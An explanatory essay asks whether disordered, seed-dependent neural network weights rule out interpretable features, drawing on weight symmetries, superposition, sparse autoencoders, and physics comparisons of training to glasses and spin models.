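# Whether disordered weights prevent interpretable features in a neural network's activations

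## Weights, activations and function: the terms of the question

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Much of this work looks inside the network for structure that a person can name, such as a component that responds to curved edges in a picture. Two networks with the same design and training data but different random starting points end up with different internal numbers. Some physicists have compared the outcome to a glass, a material that freezes into one of many disordered arrangements. Whether such disorder hinders interpretation depends on which internal numbers one means.

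### A layered network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through layers. The smallest useful case has a single hidden layer between input and output. For an input x, the hidden layer computes h = σ(W₁x + b₁), and the output layer computes y = W₂h + b₂. W₁ and W₂ are matrices, b₁ and b₂ are lists of offsets called biases, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each entry separately. A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of h belongs to one hidden neuron.

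The entries of the matrices and biases are the network's weights, also called parameters. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. The entries of h are activations, the numbers the network computes internally for one input, so they change with the input. The function is the mapping from x to y, regardless of the computation in between. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares a language model's weights to a perfect map of a person's brain, and its activations to readings from electrodes on every neuron.

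Researchers do not know how to choose good weights in advance, so they start from random values. A training algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the correct answer slightly more likely. The model seed is the random number that sets the initial weights and often the order of the training data. Changing only the model seed leads to different final weights.

### Many weight settings, one function

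Some of that difference has no effect on the function. A weight symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the function the same for every input. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey the known cases in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. The simplest is reordering the neurons in a hidden layer. If two neurons swap positions, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the output stays the same. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) explains this for a two-layer network. Because σ acts on every entry in the same way, reordering the entries before σ gives the same result as reordering them after. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders, all with the same function.

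ReLU neurons allow rescaling too. For any positive number α, ReLU(αz) equals α·ReLU(z). Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. Since α can be any positive number, each ReLU network belongs to a continuous family of networks with the same function.

Two networks with two neurons each show both symmetries at once.

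| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 3·ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 0.5·ReLU(−2x) + 1.5·ReLU(2x) |
| Incoming weights | 1, −1 | −2, 2 |
| Outgoing weights | 3, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| Activations at x = 2 | 2, 0 | 0, 4 |
| Output at x = 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Activations at x = −2 | 0, 2 | 4, 0 |
| Output at x = −2 | 2 | 2 |

No weight in A equals the weight in the same position in B, yet both networks return 3x for every positive input and −x for every negative one. The activations also differ, because the symmetry reorders and rescales them along with the weights. A's first neuron is B's second, at twice the size. Swapping the two neurons and halving one of them makes the activations agree on every input. Both networks therefore perform the same computation, in which one neuron is active for positive inputs, the other is active for negative inputs, and the positive side counts three times as much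 toward the output.

*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a rule for telling the two apart. If a quantity changes under a function-preserving transformation, it is a property of the particular choice of parameters, not of the learned function. The sum of squared weights is such a quantity, since it is 12 in network A and 10.5 in network B. By contrast, multiplying the absolute value of each neuron's incoming weight by its outgoing weight and adding the results gives 4 in both networks. This is the amount by which the function's slope jumps at x = 0, from −1 to 3.

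Networks that compute the same function can differ in more than the order and scale of their activations. Adding a third neuron, ReLU(x − 1), to network A with an outgoing weight of zero would leave the function unchanged, but the activations would now indicate whether x exceeds 1. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, proved that a broad class of weight symmetries acts on activations only by adding, duplicating and scaling the signals that neurons carry. Given spare neurons, two networks with exactly the same function can have nearly uncorrelated kernels (tables of inner products between a layer's activations on pairs of inputs).

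This freedom is limited, though, because Network A's function has a kink at x = 0, and every equivalent network must keep at least one neuron that switches there. Theiss and colleagues also showed that, under certain conditions, which Network A meets, choosing the equivalent network with the smallest sum of squared weights leaves only one possible kernel. Network A's smallest version with two neurons is √3·ReLU(√3·x) + ReLU(−x), whose squared weights add up to 8. These proofs cover networks with one hidden layer and do not establish how close ordinary training of a large model comes to the smallest solution.

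The third symmetry is rotation, which requires a suitable architecture. Language models are mostly transformers, in which a series of blocks read from and add to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that rotating this stream need not change the model's output. The only nonlinear step on the stream itself is a normalisation called RMSNorm, which treats the list as a vector and divides it by its length. A rotation leaves that length unchanged, so rotating and then normalising gives the same result as normalising and then rotating. If every matrix that writes to the stream includes the rotation, and every matrix that reads from it includes the reverse rotation, the two cancel. Models with the older LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, must first be converted by moving the subtraction into neighbouring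 matrices.

Rotation works only in some parts of a model. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) ranks components by the changes they permit. Smooth entry-by-entry rules such as GELU permit only reordering, RMSNorm permits rotation, and purely linear parts permit any invertible map. The linear parts include the matrices inside an attention head, which carries information between positions in a text. The head's query and key matrices enter the calculation only as a product, so a change to one can undo a change to the other.

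Even this list is incomplete for ReLU networks. When a = 0, the neuron ReLU(ax + b) outputs zero for every input whether b is 0 or −1, but no reordering or rescaling turns one setting into the other. Zhao and colleagues call such cases hidden symmetries.

Independently trained networks can differ by more than a symmetry. Theiss and colleagues trained two-neuron ReLU networks on XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Random starting points led to six distinct solutions in two families, which both solve the task but compute different functions. Equal success in training therefore doesn't show that two networks compute the same function, yet most comparisons between trained networks can rely only on equal success.

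### Features, circuits and superposition

A layer with n neurons produces n activations for each input, which can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in that activation space. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curved boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron at its own orientation. Each of these features corresponds to a single neuron, but in general a feature's direction is a fixed mixture of many neurons.

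Whether single neurons are worth interpreting depends on the symmetries of the activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes layers with a privileged basis from spaces without one, such as the residual stream. A layer has a privileged basis when something makes its individual neurons special, such as a ReLU applied to each entry separately. Nothing does this in the residual stream, where a rotation changes every coordinate but preserves the angles between directions. It therefore makes much more sense to ask whether a direction there tracks a property of the text than to ask what a single coordinate stands for.

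The word "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues consider three and lean towards calling a feature any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. That definition requires features to be reproducible, so a direction that appeared in only one training run would not qualify. The looser definition counts any property that a network represents, and experiments would then have to determine whether features are reproducible.

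A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. In InceptionV1, the curve detectors take input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. Olah and colleagues examined the 5 × 5 grid of weights that links an early detector to a later one of the same orientation, and found strong positive weights along the shape of the curve, so the later neuron becomes active when the earlier one is active at successive points along a curve. They could interpret these weights only because they already knew what the neurons at both ends responded to.

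Many neurons have no single meaning. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly orthogonal. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

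The pentagon arrangement causes interference between features. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so one active feature also produces a reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour. If features are rare, two seldom occur together, and a nonlinear step can filter out the small false readings. A space of n dimensions holds only n exactly orthogonal directions, but the number of almost orthogonal ones grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is unclear how far results from such small networks carry over to real ones.

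If superposition is common, inspecting neurons one at a time will miss most features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the hypothesis behind the usual remedy: dense activations are sparse combinations of many more meaningful directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to find those directions. It rewrites each list of activations h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In lightly simplified notation, the version in Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, is:

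z = σ(E·h + b)

ĥ = D·z + c

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α·R(z)

The first line encodes h as a longer list z, with one non-negative number for each dictionary entry. The columns of the matrix D are the dictionary's directions, and the second line adds them up in the proportions given by z to produce ĥ, an approximation of h. Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the biases b and c to make L small. The first term of L measures the error of the approximation. R(z) penalises the use of many entries at once, and α sets the strength of that penalty. A popular variant, TopK, makes z sparse by keeping only the k largest entries and setting the others to zero.

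Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, applied the method to a model of antibody sequences and looked for signs of CDRH3, a stretch of the antibody that helps it bind to its target. The neurons that correlated best with CDRH3 were active all along the sequence, in no recognisable pattern, whereas the corresponding dictionary entries were active at CDRH3.

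### Two kinds of seed

An SAE is a network too, and its training also starts from random weights. The dictionary seed is the random number that sets them. In some experiments, such as those in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), it also determines which data samples the SAE trains on. The dictionary seed is separate from the model seed, which was used earlier to train the network under study.

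Confusing differences between dictionaries with differences between language models leads to wrong conclusions about disorder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the model and data fixed and varied only the dictionary's random seed. Gerasimov and colleagues did the same with 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 dictionary entries. In both experiments, the language model's weights stay the same and a given text always produces the same activations, so any disagreement between the dictionaries cannot come from differences between the weights of separately trained language models.

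*Polymorphism Is Rotation*, by the independent researcher McCann (2026), compares nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, trained separately with different model seeds. Fitting one SAE to each of two such copies usually changes both the model seed and the dictionary seed, so a mismatch between the dictionaries could come from either. Fitting a second SAE to the same copy gives a baseline for how much disagreement the dictionary seed produces by itself. The order of dictionary entries is arbitrary, like the order of neurons, so the comparison has to match entries by direction first.

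### The question

When two training runs differ only in the model seed, part of the difference between their final weights may be due to symmetry, which has no effect on what the networks compute. The rest may reflect different functions that do equally well on the training task, or different internal ways of computing the same function. Suppose this remainder is glassy, meaning that it is a product of accident and history that nobody can explain weight by weight. Features, however, are directions in activation space, and researchers identify them by what happens in the network on particular inputs. The question is what unexplained differences in the weights would imply for these features.

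## The argument from disordered weights to unreadable networks

One possible answer is that disorder in the weights leaves nothing inside the network to interpret. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. Training freezes a network's weights into one of many disordered configurations.
2. The model seed, not the task, determines which configuration that is.
3. The network's activations inherit the disorder of its weights.
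4. Nobody can explain a structure that has no reason in the task.
5. Therefore nobody can learn how the network works by inspecting its internals.

This argument is reconstructed from parts that different people hold, and no single author is known to defend all of it. Premise 1 comes from physicists' comparison of networks with glasses, and whether that comparison holds is an empirical question. The closest thing to a single source for the other premises is *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning*, an August 2024 essay by the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram. He trained small networks to compute a function of one variable and got a different network from each run, which is consistent with premise 2. He also plotted the values inside a simplified network, neuron by neuron, and found that they did little to explain it, which comes close to premise 3. His analogy for premise 4 is a wall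 built from stones found lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's pattern is that those stones were available. Wolfram concludes that people can't expect a "global human-level explanation" of a trained system, but he bases this on a property of computation in general rather than on glassy disorder.

Premise 2 is less damaging than it looks. In networks A and B, compared earlier, chance could decide which neuron responds to positive inputs, but the function still requires some neuron to switch at x = 0. The seed can select the configuration while the task fixes part of every successful configuration, and someone who accepted premise 4 could still explain that part.

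Premise 3 depends on how activations arise from weights, which mathematics and experiments can investigate. Premise 4 is a claim about explanation. If premise 4 is false, the conclusion does not follow, even if the weights and activations are both as disordered as the argument supposes.

People often confuse this argument with three others: that a network contains too many numbers, that small changes to those numbers have unpredictable effects, and that the computation has no shorter description. None of these depends on the weights differing between seeds.

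### Too many numbers

The best-known complaint about the numbers comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he writes that nobody knows what goes on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices" of a trained model, and that graphs of where a model focuses its attention don't show whether it was planning to kill people. This claim describes what researchers knew at the time and doesn't prove that they could never learn more. Yudkowsky separately argues that a model's contents are very likely alien and wouldn't translate into human concepts even if someone could see past the numbers. That could be true of every training run, so it doesn't depend on the seed either.

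In *Reading Made-Up Minds*, Steele describes the complaint that a trained network stores its knowledge as many numbers without visible meaning, so training seems to be the only way to program it. Steele traces this complaint to "The New Connectionism", the epilogue that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert wrote for the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*. According to Liu's *Reading Perceptron Book*, they added the epilogue and a prologue to the 1972 text because they felt that readers had missed its lesson. Steele agrees that nobody can write the weights by hand, but this does not imply that nobody can understand them after training.

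In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) described a "mystique" around machines whose learned information is supposedly "distributed throughout" the network. They suspected that when such machines succeeded, a fairly small part of the network was usually responsible.

They also gave an example with weights that anyone can read. A perceptron adds up weighted pieces of evidence and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Theirs computes whether a seesaw will tip to the right when pebbles lie on some of its seven equally spaced positions. Position i has weight i − 4, and the threshold is zero. The weights run from −3 to 3, and each is the position's distance from the pivot, negative on the left. A seesaw with a million positions would need a million weights, but an equally short formula would describe them all, so having many weights is not enough to make a network unreadable. These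 weights are also easier to read because each multiplies an input with a known meaning, which is not true of most weights in a deep network.

Another reply to the complaint about numbers compares a network to a gas. A participant in an online exchange about AI security pointed out that an engine contains around 10²³ gas molecules, far more than the 175 billion numbers in a large language model. Engineers can control an engine without tracking its molecules because quantities such as pressure and temperature obey simple laws. Similarly, the objects worth studying in a network might be at a much higher level than single weights.

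The analogy shows that a system with very many parts can still obey simple laws, but not that those laws would reveal what a particular network has learned. Another participant objected that the simple laws physicists have found for networks, such as those for choosing initial weights, hold almost regardless of the training data, so they would apply to a network trained on garbage as well as to one trained on sensible text. Large networks produce smooth training curves, much as large numbers of molecules produce smooth bulk behaviour, but Wolfram similarly thinks it is unclear whether such regularities reveal anything about how a network processes information.

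Another objection is that a single weight can matter a great deal to a language model, while no single molecule matters to an engine. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that removing one weight, which they call a super weight, can destroy a model's ability to generate text. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by three orders of magnitude.

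Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test on five models by setting the weights at the published positions to zero. Perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all five. In OLMo-7B it rose from 9.59 to 42,024, although accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. In five other models, they chose weights by size alone, and removing these had no measurable effect. Choosing by size may have missed the super weights in these models, so the result doesn't show that they have none.

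Super weights are a real difference between a network and a gas, because an average over billions of weights would hide them. But they do not much hinder inspection, since Yu and colleagues could find them by running a model once. Researchers can also read any weight exactly, change it and run the model again, which nobody can do with a molecule in an engine.

Finding an important weight is not enough to understand it. Subramanian and colleagues trained the largest weights of OLMo-1B, between 100 and 8,192 of them, and kept the rest fixed. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test fell from about 61% to about 25%, the level of guessing. When they trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the layers where super weights occur, accuracy rose to 64%. They conclude that the important weights depend on their relations to the others. This suggests that a list of super weights would explain little without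 an account of how they relate to the weights around them.

### Small changes with large effects

Participants in the same exchange also cited super weights as evidence that networks are chaotic in their weights, meaning that a small change to the weights can produce a large change in behaviour. But setting an unusually large weight to zero is a large change, so its effect on behaviour isn't evidence of chaos, any more than an engine stopping when someone removes the fuel pump is.

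Rounding is a better test because it changes many weights slightly. Wolfram rounded the weights of a small network to discrete levels and found that it still basically worked, and he notes that the same is true of large networks. Super weights produce unusually large activations, and Yu and colleagues found that simple rounding could compete with the best compression methods if the model kept those activations at high precision. Most weights therefore seem to tolerate small errors. One participant said this is to be expected, because a network with extremely sensitive weights would be hard to train.

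Some inputs may still lie so close to a decision boundary that a tiny change in the weights alters the output. That would make it harder to predict how a model behaves after further training. Researchers could still inspect the current model, because its weights have definite values.

### No shorter description

Wolfram's own argument rests on computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to find out its result is to carry out every step.

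His main examples are rule arrays, grids in which each cell follows one of two simple update rules. The choice of rule at each position acts as a weight. In one experiment, the goal was a pattern that starts from a single black cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps. Training repeatedly switched the rule at one random position and kept the switch unless it made the result worse. This worked, and different random sequences of switches produced different arrays. A person can solve the problem by putting a single cell with the second rule in the right place. Random switching normally missed that solution, and most of the arrays it found looked as though they just happened to work.

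If Wolfram is right about these arrays, the difficulty would remain even if every training run produced the same one, because reaching the same computation repeatedly does not create a shortcut for it. His argument does not depend on differences between seeds, which are a symptom in his account.

His evidence is suggestive at best for large networks. The arrays learned small tasks by random mutation, while language models learn from gradients, which indicate how to adjust each weight. He also judged that the arrays had no identifiable mechanism largely because their pictures looked complicated, and he expects the processes to be irreducible but doesn't prove it. He does say that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", parts of its behaviour that have a simpler description. Interpretable features would be such pockets, so his position allows partial narratives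 of a network but not a complete one.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, describes the related worry that as systems grow more complex, faithful explanations of them do too, until the explanations are useless. He replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up on those. This is a good reason to try, but complete access to a system does not guarantee a short explanation of it. Potts grants that current approaches to explanation may not succeed.

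The lack of a short account of the whole network may matter less than it seems. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Minsky (1990) argued that researchers should stop looking for a theory of intelligence as compact as those in physics. He thought the brain's abilities come from thousands of specialised subsystems, and that biology was a better model than physics. Such a system would have no single law, but a person could still describe its parts one at a time.

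### Contingent structure and unintelligible structure

That leaves premise 4, which confuses why a structure came out as it did with how it works. A structure is contingent if the same task could equally well have led to a different one. It is unintelligible if no description a person could use accounts for what it does. Wolfram's wall is contingent because it was built from whatever stones happened to be available, but an engineer could still work out which stones support which others and what would fall if someone pulled one out.

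A compiled program shows the difference more precisely. A compiler translates a program into processor instructions and decides which register, a small storage slot in the processor, holds each value. Suppose a compiler chooses registers at random for a program that computes price × quantity + postage. With 16 registers, there are 16 × 15 × 14 = 3,360 ways to place the three inputs. In one compiled copy, the price is in register 7, the quantity in register 2 and the postage in register 11.

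Nothing in the task explains why the price is in register 7, but an engineer who has this copy can still find out what register 7 does. The instructions multiply the number in register 7 by the number in register 2, then add the number in register 11. If the quantity in register 2 is 4, raising the number in register 7 by 1 raises the total by 4. Another copy would probably keep the price in a different register, but the engineer's account of this copy would still be correct.

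The same holds when the scrambling affects every number at once. Suppose a network has a two-dimensional internal space in which the first coordinate is 1 for French text and the second is 1 for questions. Someone rotates the space by a random angle and adjusts the surrounding weights so that the output stays the same. Ashkboos and colleagues proved that the main internal space of a language model can be rotated in this way.

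| Text | Activations before rotation | Activations after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| English statement | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| French statement | 1, 0 | 0.8, 0.6 |
| English question | 0, 1 | −0.6, 0.8 |
| French question | 1, 1 | 0.2, 1.4 |

After the rotation, both coordinates mix the two properties, and nothing in the task determines the values 0.8 and 0.6. A researcher can still recover the feature for French by subtracting the average activation for the English texts, (−0.3, 0.4), from the average for the French texts, (0.5, 1.0), which gives (0.8, 0.6). Multiplying each text's first coordinate by 0.8 and its second by 0.6, then adding the results, gives 1 for both French texts and 0 for both English ones.

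A random rotation of a 4,096-dimensional space involves more than eight million independent numbers, none of which comes from the task. The calculation is still the same, but it requires the researcher to know in advance which property to look for.

Both examples scramble something that was readable to begin with. Steele, who also compares networks to compiled programs, notes that no readable source for a network ever existed as text. The examples therefore show that an arbitrary arrangement would not destroy a structure that people can read, but they don't show that every trained network contains one.

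A defender of premise 4 could answer that the seed may determine not only the arrangement but also which method the network uses. But suppose the compiler chooses at random between two ways of sorting a list. One inserts each item into its place in a growing sorted list, and the other splits the list in half, sorts both halves and merges them. The task fixes only the final order, so the method is contingent, yet an engineer can read either one. To rule out inspection, the defender has to show that the method has no usable description. A random choice of method doesn't show that, so the defender has to borrow from Wolfram's irreducibility or Yudkowsky's alien concepts.

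Researchers can therefore inspect a direction that does not recur across seeds, even if a direction must recur to count as a feature under the definition that Elhage and colleagues favour.

Recurrence is not sufficient for a readable network either. If every seed led to exactly the same weights, premise 2 would be false, but the network could still be unreadable. Copying a file of weights produces perfect recurrence, but the copy is no easier to read than the original.

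### What recurrence is good for

Findings are more useful when the structure they describe recurs in separately trained networks, because researchers who understand it can look for it in the next network instead of starting again. Developers replace their models often, so this could save a lot of work. But some findings carry over and others don't. Super weights exist in several models, but the rule of picking out the largest weights did not carry over. Those models differ in design as well as in seed, so comparing them does not show the effect of changing the seed alone.

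Finding the same feature in a second network can also help rule out an interpretation fitted to noise. Suppose a researcher checks 10,000 neurons for a link with some property of text, and an unrelated neuron has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the check. About ten neurons will pass by chance. Repeating the search in a second network won't reveal that these matches are due to chance, because about ten will pass there too. A second network helps if the researcher first makes a more detailed prediction, such as which earlier neurons should feed into the one in question and with what signs, because chance would rarely reproduce all of those details.

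Testing a single network on many inputs can provide some of the same protection. Yu and colleagues had identified super weights from one pass through a model, so the result might have been an accident of the input. Subramanian and colleagues therefore ran OLMo-1B on 1,000 random samples of text. The same nine weight positions produced the largest activation spikes on every sample, while the next most consistent position did so on 63.3% of them. Another training run of OLMo-1B might well produce spikes at other positions, but the nine positions would still be consistent across these samples in the network they tested.

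## Whether trained networks resemble glasses

Premise 1 of the argument, that training freezes weights into one of many disordered configurations, comes from the physics of glasses. A liquid that cools slowly may form a crystal, in which the molecules repeat a regular pattern. If it cools too quickly, the molecules almost stop moving before they reach that order, and it becomes a glass, a solid about as irregular inside as a liquid. Physicists call a system glassy when it has many disordered metastable states, relaxes slowly and depends on its history. A trained network could have all, some or none of these properties.

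### Frustration, quenched disorder and ageing

The simplest models of glassy behaviour use spins, tiny magnets that point either up (+1) or down (−1). Suppose three spins sit at the corners of a triangle, and each pair has a lower energy when its spins point in opposite directions. The total energy is:

E = s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₃s₁

Each term is −1 for an opposed pair and +1 for an aligned pair. If the first spin points up and the second down, the third must match one of them, so at most two pairs can be opposed. The lowest energy is therefore −1, not the −3 that three opposed pairs would give. Physicists use the term frustration when no configuration can satisfy every local constraint. Six of the eight configurations share the lowest energy, so the triangle has no single best arrangement.

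Nothing in the triangle is random. Quenched disorder is randomness that stays fixed on the time scale of interest. *Comparing Dynamics* (Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues, 2018) uses "quenched" for coefficients that are random when a system is prepared and constant afterwards. A spin glass has both frustration and quenched disorder. Its spins interact through couplings with random, fixed strengths and signs, which makes many of its loops frustrated.

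In a structural glass, such as window glass, the disorder lies in the positions of the molecules. The same few force laws apply throughout the material, so there are no random couplings. *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks* (Kerr Winter and Janssen, 2025) describes caging, in which a particle in such a glass is held in place by its neighbours for a long time before it escapes. Spin glasses show a similar pause, although spins don't push each other aside.

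A metastable state is a configuration that no small change can improve, although better ones exist elsewhere. To reach a better one, the system must first cross a barrier of higher energy. Ageing is a change in how fast the system moves as it gets older. To detect it, physicists wait for a time t_w after cooling, record the configuration, and measure how far the system has moved after a further time t:

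Δ(t_w, t_w + t) = average over all parts i of (w_i(t_w + t) − w_i(t_w))²

This displacement depends only on t in equilibrium, but in an ageing system it also depends on t_w, and an older system takes longer to move the same distance.

### What plays the part of the molecules

Researchers have compared neural networks to glasses in two ways. Most treat the weights as the moving parts and the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, as the energy. The training data then act as quenched disorder because they are irregular but stay fixed while the weights move. Training from random weights resembles sudden cooling.

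By contrast, *Neural Networks as Spin Models* (Barney, Winer and Galitski, 2024) treats the neurons as spins and the weights as fixed couplings between them. The weights are the quenched disorder, and the energy depends on which neurons are up or down. This mapping describes which patterns of neuron states a given set of weights favours, rather than how the weights move during training, as the other mapping does. A network could be glassy under one mapping and not the other.

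### Training as sudden cooling

Baity-Jesi and colleagues trained four networks on standard sets of small images, such as the handwritten digits of MNIST and the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, and tracked the loss and the displacement of the weights. The simplest network had one hidden layer of 10,000 neurons, and the deepest was ResNet18, an image classifier with 18 hidden layers and about 20 million weights. They compared the networks with the 3-spin model, a well-understood glass whose energy is a sum of products of three spins with random coefficients. After a sudden cooling, the 3-spin model gets stuck far above its lowest energy, and the time it would need to reach that energy grows exponentially with its size.

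The networks' loss barely changed at first, then fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time, and finally levelled off near zero. The networks aged like a glass while the loss was falling. Once it was close to zero, the ageing stopped and the weights moved by diffusion, a random drift driven by the noise of training on small batches of data.

The networks reached the bottom of the loss landscape, so Baity-Jesi and colleagues concluded that training had not involved crossing large barriers, which would have taken far longer. They attributed the slowdown to a growing number of flat directions, changes to the weights that hardly affect the loss. The simplest network also aged, although earlier theory suggests that such a network has no barriers if its hidden layer is large enough. Ageing during training alone therefore does not show that a network is trapped.

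The result changed when they cut the simplest network to 10 hidden neurons. Its loss stayed well above zero, and its displacement curves looked like those of a glass, possibly because the network was stuck in poor local minima. They conjectured that there are two phases, an easy one where networks are overparametrised (they have more than enough weights to fit the training data) and a hard one where networks are underparametrised and training is glassy.

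Kerr Winter and Janssen followed this up by comparing about ten thousand networks with structural glasses instead of a spin model. Each network had six hidden layers and between 4,830 and 34,522 weights, and most learned to tell odd digits from even ones. They first trained each network normally, then continued training with added random noise whose strength corresponded to temperature.

The loss did resemble glassy materials in two ways. First, with a strong penalty on large weights, it had a single minimum where every weight was zero, but with a weaker penalty it had many separate minima, and different starting points led to different ones. Second, without the penalty, networks could reach a loss of almost zero once they had about 0.18 weights per training image, or roughly 10,800 weights for the 60,000 images in MNIST, though some starting points still failed above this size. A similar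 change occurs in packed particles, which jam when there is no longer room for all of them to avoid touching.

The motion of the weights was less glass-like. Relaxation times in a glass grow dramatically on cooling, and Kerr Winter and Janssen treat growth without limit as the defining characteristic of a glass. In the underparametrised and penalised networks, the relaxation time rose in inverse proportion to temperature and then levelled off. In the overparametrised networks, it stayed inversely proportional to temperature at every temperature above zero, as it would for freely drifting particles. None of the networks showed caging, possibly because a cage in a glass is about as wide as a particle, while valleys in the loss have no typical width.

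Other signs were mixed. At low temperature, the underparametrised and penalised networks aged, but the overparametrised ones never did. The weights also separated into a slow group and a fast group, as particles do in a glass, though in the overparametrised networks this happened with MNIST but not with CIFAR-10. On average, the weights' overlap with their earlier values decayed as a power of time, with an exponent of −0.48, close to the −0.5 that one theory of structural glasses predicts. But another power law that seemed to match the theory was simply an effect of the penalty on large weights, so a matching exponent is weak evidence by itself. Overall, the experiments showed no unambiguous glass phase.

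The two studies' results on ageing in overparametrised networks don't conflict, because they cover different stages of training. Baity-Jesi and colleagues saw ageing while the loss was still falling, and Kerr Winter and Janssen started measuring after ordinary training had brought the networks close to zero loss. Both found that once the loss is near zero, the weights of an overparametrised network drift across a flat region without getting trapped.

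### Neurons as spins

The mapping of Barney and colleagues gives a clearer case of a glass, but mainly before training. They assigned the following energy to each pattern of up and down neurons, where J_ij is the weight between neurons i and j:

E = −Σ J_ij·s_i·s_j

A positive weight lowers the energy when the two neurons it connects are in the same state, and a negative weight lowers it when they are in opposite states. Random weights therefore produce quenched disorder and frustration. Barney and colleagues showed analytically that an untrained network corresponds to a layered version of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, a classic spin glass. Below a melting temperature, the model's spins can freeze into many different patterns.

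They also derived this temperature. If every layer has n neurons and the random weights have variance C/n, a network with L weight matrices melts at:

T = √(2C·cos(π/(L + 2)))

With C = 1 and four weight matrices, this is about 1.32, and it approaches 1.41 as layers are added. The temperature is a property of the imagined spins, and an actual network has no such setting.

Barney and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 512 neurons on MNIST. One version used ReLU neurons, and another used neurons limited to the values +1 and −1. In both, the spin-glass transition soon disappeared. A single pattern and its mirror image appeared at the melting temperature, instead of a very large number of frozen patterns. The researchers call this hidden order and speculate that it encodes the classification task. When they made the learning rate 100 times smaller, the change came several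 passes through the data later, which supports the link to learning.

The researchers calculated the eigenvalues of the coupling matrix, which measure the strength of its patterns. After training, most eigenvalues kept the distribution they had in the random network, while a few grew and separated from the rest. The trained weights therefore combined a large random-looking part with a few strong patterns that came from training. Someone who looked only at the overall distribution could easily miss those patterns.

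These results apply only near the melting temperature, and the spins could freeze into more patterns at lower temperatures. The spin model's couplings also act in both directions, while the network passes signals only from input to output, so a frozen pattern of spins is not the same as the activations for a particular image.

*A Spin Glass Characterization of Neural Networks* (2025) uses a related mapping to study individual networks. It builds a spin system from each network, samples several copies of it at different temperatures and measures how much they overlap. The resulting curves reflect the network's training and capacity. Spin-glass theory is therefore useful for describing a network, but that does not show that the network's training got stuck.

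### Memorisation as a glassy state

A more recent comparison concerns grokking, in which a network fits its training examples almost perfectly but fails on new ones until it has trained for much longer. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) studied this in single-layer transformers. One task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 67. There are 4,489 possible pairs, and the network trained on half of them.

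To find out how many weight settings memorise and how many generalise, they measured entropy, the logarithm of the volume of weight space with a given training loss and test accuracy. Their sampling method repeatedly pushes the network away from combinations of loss and accuracy it has already visited, so it also explores settings that ordinary training rarely reaches.

At low training loss, the weight settings that generalised took up far more volume than those that only memorised, and no barrier separated the two. Ordinary training still spent a long time among the memorising settings. Zhang and colleagues compare the quick fall in training loss to rapid cooling, which leaves the network in a glassy state. In their account, the later generalisation is a relaxation towards equilibrium, which is slow because the gradients are tiny once the training loss is low.

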